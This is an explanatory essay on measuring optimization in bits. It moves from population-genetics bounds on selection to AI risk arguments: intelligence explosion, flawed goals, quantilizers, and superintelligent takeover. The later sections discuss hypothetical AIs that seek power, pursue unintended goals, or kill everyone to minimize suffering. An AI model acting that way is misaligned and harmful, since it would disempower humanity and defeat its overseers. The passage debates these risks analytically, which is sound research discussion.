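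Only weak selection comes close to the maximum gain per unit of cost. Suppose a gene starts as one copy among 100 individuals, so it has a 1% chance of taking over by drift. If only its carrier reproduces, the gene takes over immediately. This gains log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, but the cost C is also 6.6 bits, so the gain is 1 bit per unit of cost. If selection raises the 1% chance only slightly, it gains far fewer bits in total, but up to 100 bits per unit of cost. Strong selection is inefficient because much of its cost goes into changing the path to the outcome, for example by making the takeover faster.

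With N = 10,000 and C = 0.03, the bound would allow a sexual species to accumulate 600 million bits in a million generations, a tenth of the human genome's capacity. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and some may have reversed earlier changes.

They have no general bound for maintaining information against mutation and drift. For a single gene with two versions and mutation rate μ, strong selection maintains about 0.69/μ bits for each unit of C per generation, and weak selection up to about

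N / [μ(1 + 4Nμ)]

In large populations, the second expression approaches 1/(4μ²), which has the same inverse square as Wei Dai's simulation.

Hledík and colleagues also simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 freely recombining genes, where each good version multiplied fitness by 1.01. Ns was only 0.4, and selection maintained just 0.088 bits per gene, which corresponds to having the good version about two thirds of the time. Together, the genes contained 88 bits, although C was only 0.0012 bits per generation. Selection can therefore change a trait substantially through many genes, even if it barely affects each one. Recombination is important for this. Chris Watkins has shown that populations without it can maintain at most on the order of (ln N)/μ bits, however strong selection is.

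### Bits and the quality of a design

Counting every position where a change would be harmful can easily overestimate the information in a genome. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, discuss a model in which the effect of each position depends on all the others. A bacterium with 5 million positions starts with a random genome and evolves by single helpful mutations. After about 17 of them, every further change is harmful and evolution stops. At 2 bits per position, the count gives 10 million bits, even though nearly the whole genome is still random.

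Their own measure is always within 4 bits of

log₂(Ω/Q)

where Ω is the number of possible types and Q is the number that are at least as fit as the one observed. This is Yudkowsky's measure, with fitness as the ordering and all types equally likely by default. For the bacterium, it comes to roughly 24 bits, because the genome only has to be fitter than the 15 million others that differ from it by one letter.

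The KL divergence used by Hledík and colleagues ignores the ordering, like any KL divergence. It measures only how far selection has moved a population from the neutral distribution, which mutation and drift alone would produce. Suppose 1,024 genotypes are equally likely without selection, and selection eliminates all but A, B and C, the three in the earlier cycle. If these three keep replacing one another and each is present a third of the time, the divergence stays at log₂(1,024/3), or 8.4 bits, for as long as the cycle continues, although nothing improves.

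Ranking types by fitness doesn't solve this problem, because fitness only compares types in the same surroundings. In the wood of tall trees, a tall tree produces 80 seeds and a short one 60, so the tall tree scores higher on Peck and Waxman's measure. But a forester who wanted seeds would prefer the original wood, where every tree was short and produced 100.

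## Whether AI risk arguments can rest on one quantity of optimization

Arguments about AI risk face a gap between measures of optimization and what people care about. Three such arguments appeal to the strength of optimization. The first is that an AI that is good at AI research will improve itself faster and faster. The second is that a flawed goal does more harm the more strongly an AI pursues it. The third is that an AI able to steer the world strongly enough would be dangerous with almost any goal.

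### Growth

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that a machine better than people at designing machines would design a still better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares this process to the first nuclear reactor, where each neutron led to k new ones on average. The reaction dies out if k is below 1. At k = 1.0006, the reactor's output doubled every two minutes. For AI, k corresponds to how much new ability comes from applying one unit of ability to research.

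Ability has no agreed unit, unlike neutrons, which can be counted. Yudkowsky does not suggest bits of optimization as the unit, because the narrowness of the target a search hits "does not correspond very directly to most historical observables".

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives a formula for the growth of a system's intelligence, I:

dI/dt = O / R

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) explains Bostrom's optimization power, O, as design effort weighted by its quality. R, or "recalcitrance", is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. So Bostrom's optimization power is an input to research, whereas Yudkowsky's bits describe a result.

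What happens next depends almost entirely on R. Suppose I starts at 1, human developers contribute a constant effort of 1, and the system contributes I. Let a = ln 2/18 per month, so that the three cases below start at the same speed.

| Recalcitrance | dI/dt | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | a·I(1 + I) | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| Constant | a(1 + I) | 10.5 months | 13 years |
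| Rises as I | a(1 + I)/I | 15 months | 2,100 years |

The first row reproduces the figures in Bostrom's example, where intelligence becomes infinite at 18 months. He offers it only as an illustration and notes that physical limits would intervene. The first doubling takes about a year in every row, so early progress is weak evidence of which case we are in.

An ordering of systems from worse to better can't replace I in this formula. Yudkowsky describes a pessimistic case in which ability grows only with the logarithm of the effort invested. If the effort is 10 plus the previous system's ability, successive systems have abilities of 2.30, 2.51 and 2.527, and the limit is 2.528. Every system is better than the last, yet the total gain is less than 10%. Sotala's *AI-Foom Debate Summary* mentions a real example, the optimizing compiler, which makes other programs run faster. It can speed itself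 up once but can't improve itself further.

Thorstad doubts that growth would stay fast for long. He argues that ideas get harder to find, physical limits approach, and a single bottleneck can delay the whole process. For example, if nine tenths of a computation became instantaneous, the remaining tenth would limit the overall speedup to a factor of ten. He also cites evidence that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction.

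The chess and Go evidence depends on how playing strength is measured. Elo ratings are logarithmic, and each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. Linear growth in rating is therefore exponential growth in those odds, and neither scale is the truer measure of playing strength.

Thorstad's evidence from computer chips is also less damaging than it looks. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep chips improving at the same rate rose eighteenfold, and he concludes that recalcitrance has been rising. But with a doubling every two years, hardware capacity, H, doubled about 21 times over that period. The effort per doubling therefore rose only as H^0.19. If research effort itself grew in proportion to H, because AI researchers ran on the new chips, then

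dH/dt ∝ H · H/H^0.19 = H^1.81

which still reaches infinity in a finite time, unless physical limits stop it first. If effort grew only with the logarithm of H, doublings would eventually take longer and longer. Thorstad's better argument is therefore that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. The crucial number is how much useful research extra computing power provides, and one could estimate it in equivalents of human researchers without any general measure of optimization.

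According to Sotala, Hanson prefers the economics of innovation and growth to Yudkowsky's optimization power, because economists have tested their concepts in many situations. Economic models predict that innovations will spread among many actors, not that one project will overtake the world. *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) quotes Hanson as saying that a sudden takeover requires an AI to find a far faster way to improve itself, one that works across a very wide range of tasks and over many orders of magnitude. Hanson thinks of intelligence as a large collection of separate skills, with no single place to improve it.

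The disagreement extends to how to measure progress today. In *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, Hanson's opponent says that Hanson extrapolates from how many jobs AI has taken over, and so thinks human-level AI could be a century away. The opponent instead tracks the "breadth and depth of optimization power", and counts it as progress when self-driving cars handle more unusual situations, even if few drivers have lost their jobs. Hanson's measure has clear units but can lag far behind AI's abilities. The opponent's measure should respond sooner, but it requires deciding which domains count and how to compare gains across them.

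If optimizers have only a partial ordering, Bostrom's formula has no meaning, but the argument for AI risk doesn't need it. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, from MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky works, prefers a version by the philosopher David Chalmers. It replaces "intelligence" with programming ability and any number of specific reasoning abilities. Improvements in programming ability have to lead to further improvements in it, and the other abilities have to rise with it. One can then list certain dangerous tasks and ask how many months will pass before a system can do them. The answer could be alarming even if nothing grows to infinity. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* considers the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly cause changes that matter for safety.

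### Flawed goals

The argument about flawed goals relies on much weaker assumptions about measuring optimization. In the model by Cross and colleagues, optimizing power, k, only has to rank different settings of the same optimizer. Their theorems concern the limit as k grows, so replacing k with k² would not affect them. The argument therefore holds even if the optimizing power of different systems cannot be compared.

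More optimization doesn't necessarily do more harm. One of the paper's theorems is about an AI that values everything people value but makes different trade-offs. For example, an AI running a restaurant might value both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Among the outcomes where neither can increase without the other falling, the one people like least is the one some AI of this kind likes best. The restaurant could therefore end up serving as many meals as possible to customers who are all unhappy.

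How much people lose when an AI maximizes something other than what they value depends on the available options. Let a and b be the amounts of two good things, and suppose people value 2a + b while the AI maximizes a + 2b. If a + b can be at most 1, the best outcome for people is worth 2 to them and the AI's choice is worth 1. If instead a² + b² can be at most 1, the best outcome is worth 2.24 and the AI's choice is worth 1.79, so people lose only a fifth of the possible value. In both cases, they are better off than if they had neither good.

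Cross and colleagues also consider a world with finitely many outcomes. If people regard none of them as perfect, an AI that is wrong about a single outcome can be catastrophic. But if 99 of 1,000 outcomes are perfect (and the others aren't all equally good), the AI has to be wrong about at least 100 before optimization is certain to lead to the worst outcome. Like the earlier theorem about a thin spike, these results don't show how likely training is to produce goals with these errors.

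A regulator who wanted to cap optimization pressure at every AI company would need a scale that works across systems. KL divergence fails at this, since it isn't comparable even between two training methods. Within one design, however, bits can provide a guarantee. Cross and colleagues recommend considering quantilizers, a design by the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer picks at random, in the default proportions, from the best share s of its possible actions. No action becomes more than 1/s times as likely as it was by default, so

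expected harm ≤ (1/s) × default expected harm

With s = 1/1,024, the selection amounts to 10 bits of optimization, and it can raise a one-in-a-million chance of disaster under the default distribution to at most about one in a thousand. This bound connects bits of optimization to risk, but it relies on the default distribution already being quite safe.

### Almost any goal

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the third argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI far better than people at predicting and steering the world will probably have goals its makers did not intend, and that fully achieving nearly any such goal leaves no room for people. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, call an AI this powerful a "machine superoptimizer". Even an admirable goal could be disastrous, since an AI that wanted only to minimize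 human suffering might painlessly kill everyone.

Muehlhauser and Helm define optimization power roughly as Legg and Hutter informally define intelligence. The AI risk argument depends on a more specific comparison between the AI and everyone who would try to stop it, in the activities that would decide the conflict. A partial ordering is enough if the AI is better at all of these activities. If the AI is better at hacking but worse at repairing power stations, the ordering doesn't rank either side above the other.

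Speed could make an AI better at many things at once. MIRI calculates that an AI that thinks like a human scientist, but a million times faster, would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. It would be at least as good as the scientist at any purely mental task with a deadline. MIRI accepts that thinking speed would matter less if a discovery required building a particle accelerator first.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the argument for AI risk uses two senses of intelligence. The premise that AI will surpass people and escape their control requires general intelligence, which in people includes the ability to reflect on whether a goal is worth having. But the argument also assumes that AI could have almost any goal, which requires intelligence in the narrower sense of finding means to given ends. The argument fails if neither sense supports both premises.

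One reply is to use the narrower sense throughout. Yudkowsky argues that if a system can work out which actions lead to how many paperclips, connecting its answers to its motors produces an agent that seeks paperclips. MIRI adds that an AI could understand human morality without adopting it, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. This seems to answer the charge that the argument is invalid, but its defenders then have to show that skill at finding means, without the rest of human intelligence, would be enough to defeat humanity. A partial ordering doesn't affect this dispute, which is about which abilities to compare.

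Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, questions whether there would be a single agent to compare. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes a world of AI services, each with a limited task, that together can do anything a superintelligent agent could. These services could also automate AI research, so progress could be fast without any one system improving itself. The whole collection would have enormous optimization power if measured by its results, though no part of it would steer the world towards a goal of its own. Drexler's point weakens the third argument much more than the first. Since then, companies have built general agents that carry out long tasks, so customers evidently want more than narrow services. Developers may still be able to avoid giving such agents open-ended goals.

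Thorstad's paper on power-seeking also objects that an agent's strength doesn't show how much it would sacrifice for its goal. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned, but it has no obvious reason to overthrow humanity. The argument from power-seeking therefore needs a claim Thorstad calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", that many intelligent agents would seek power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

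Thorstad also asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence trying to cure cancer quickly, it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research. GPT-4o said it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that an AI would not take its instructions absurdly literally. It is weaker evidence about what the system would do if it had the power, because MIRI's distinction between understanding morality and being moved by it applies here too. Ordering optimizers by strength, whether totally or partially, cannot settle this question, because two equally strong optimizers may care about people to very different degrees.

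### A common factor in test scores

If AI systems that do well at one task tend to do well at others, a single number could still be useful. Researchers can look for such a number with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much as possible of the variation between models. If every pair of n tests has the same correlation ρ, the largest component accounts for a share

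(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

of the variation. With 39 tests and a correlation of 0.5, this is 51%.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that three components accounted for about 97% of the variation in standard benchmark scores across about 100 public language models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* combined 39 benchmarks into one index, which alone predicted models' individual scores well. A second component captured a pattern typical of Anthropic's Claude models, which were strong at agentic tasks relative to their general capability but weaker at vision and mathematics. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2025), in *Sloth*, predict scores from several underlying skills instead of one, partly because model families differ in how they turn size and training data into performance.

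A single number can also hide large differences between a system's abilities. MIRI notes that AI was already superhuman at chess and mental arithmetic when it was worse than people at many other tasks, and that any figure for the overall intelligence of Deep Blue or Google Maps would obscure some of their strengths and weaknesses. Newer models could, for example, all write excellent code but do no better than chance at judging which of two research proposals is more promising.

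A component analysis could easily miss a weakness that all the models share. It describes differences between models, so a test on which every model does equally badly contributes nothing to it. The general factor could account for 95% of the variation on a set of tests even if none of the models could do something very important.

Correlated scores also don't show that improving one ability improves another, which the growth argument requires. Suppose skill at programming and skill at persuasion both rise with the amount of computation used in training, but neither affects the other. The two will be almost perfectly correlated across models trained with different amounts of computation. But an AI that rewrote its own code to become a better programmer would not become more persuasive. Testing for such an effect would require improving one ability directly and measuring the others.

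Even a factor that reflected a single underlying ability would not measure power over outcomes. MIRI quotes Bostrom's example of a future AI with an IQ of 6,455. We would have "no idea of what such an AI could actually do", since it might consist of special programs for solving IQ questions. Test scores also leave out an AI's resources, its access to the world and the people working against it. Two copies of the same model get the same score, even if one can only answer questions and the other controls a power station.
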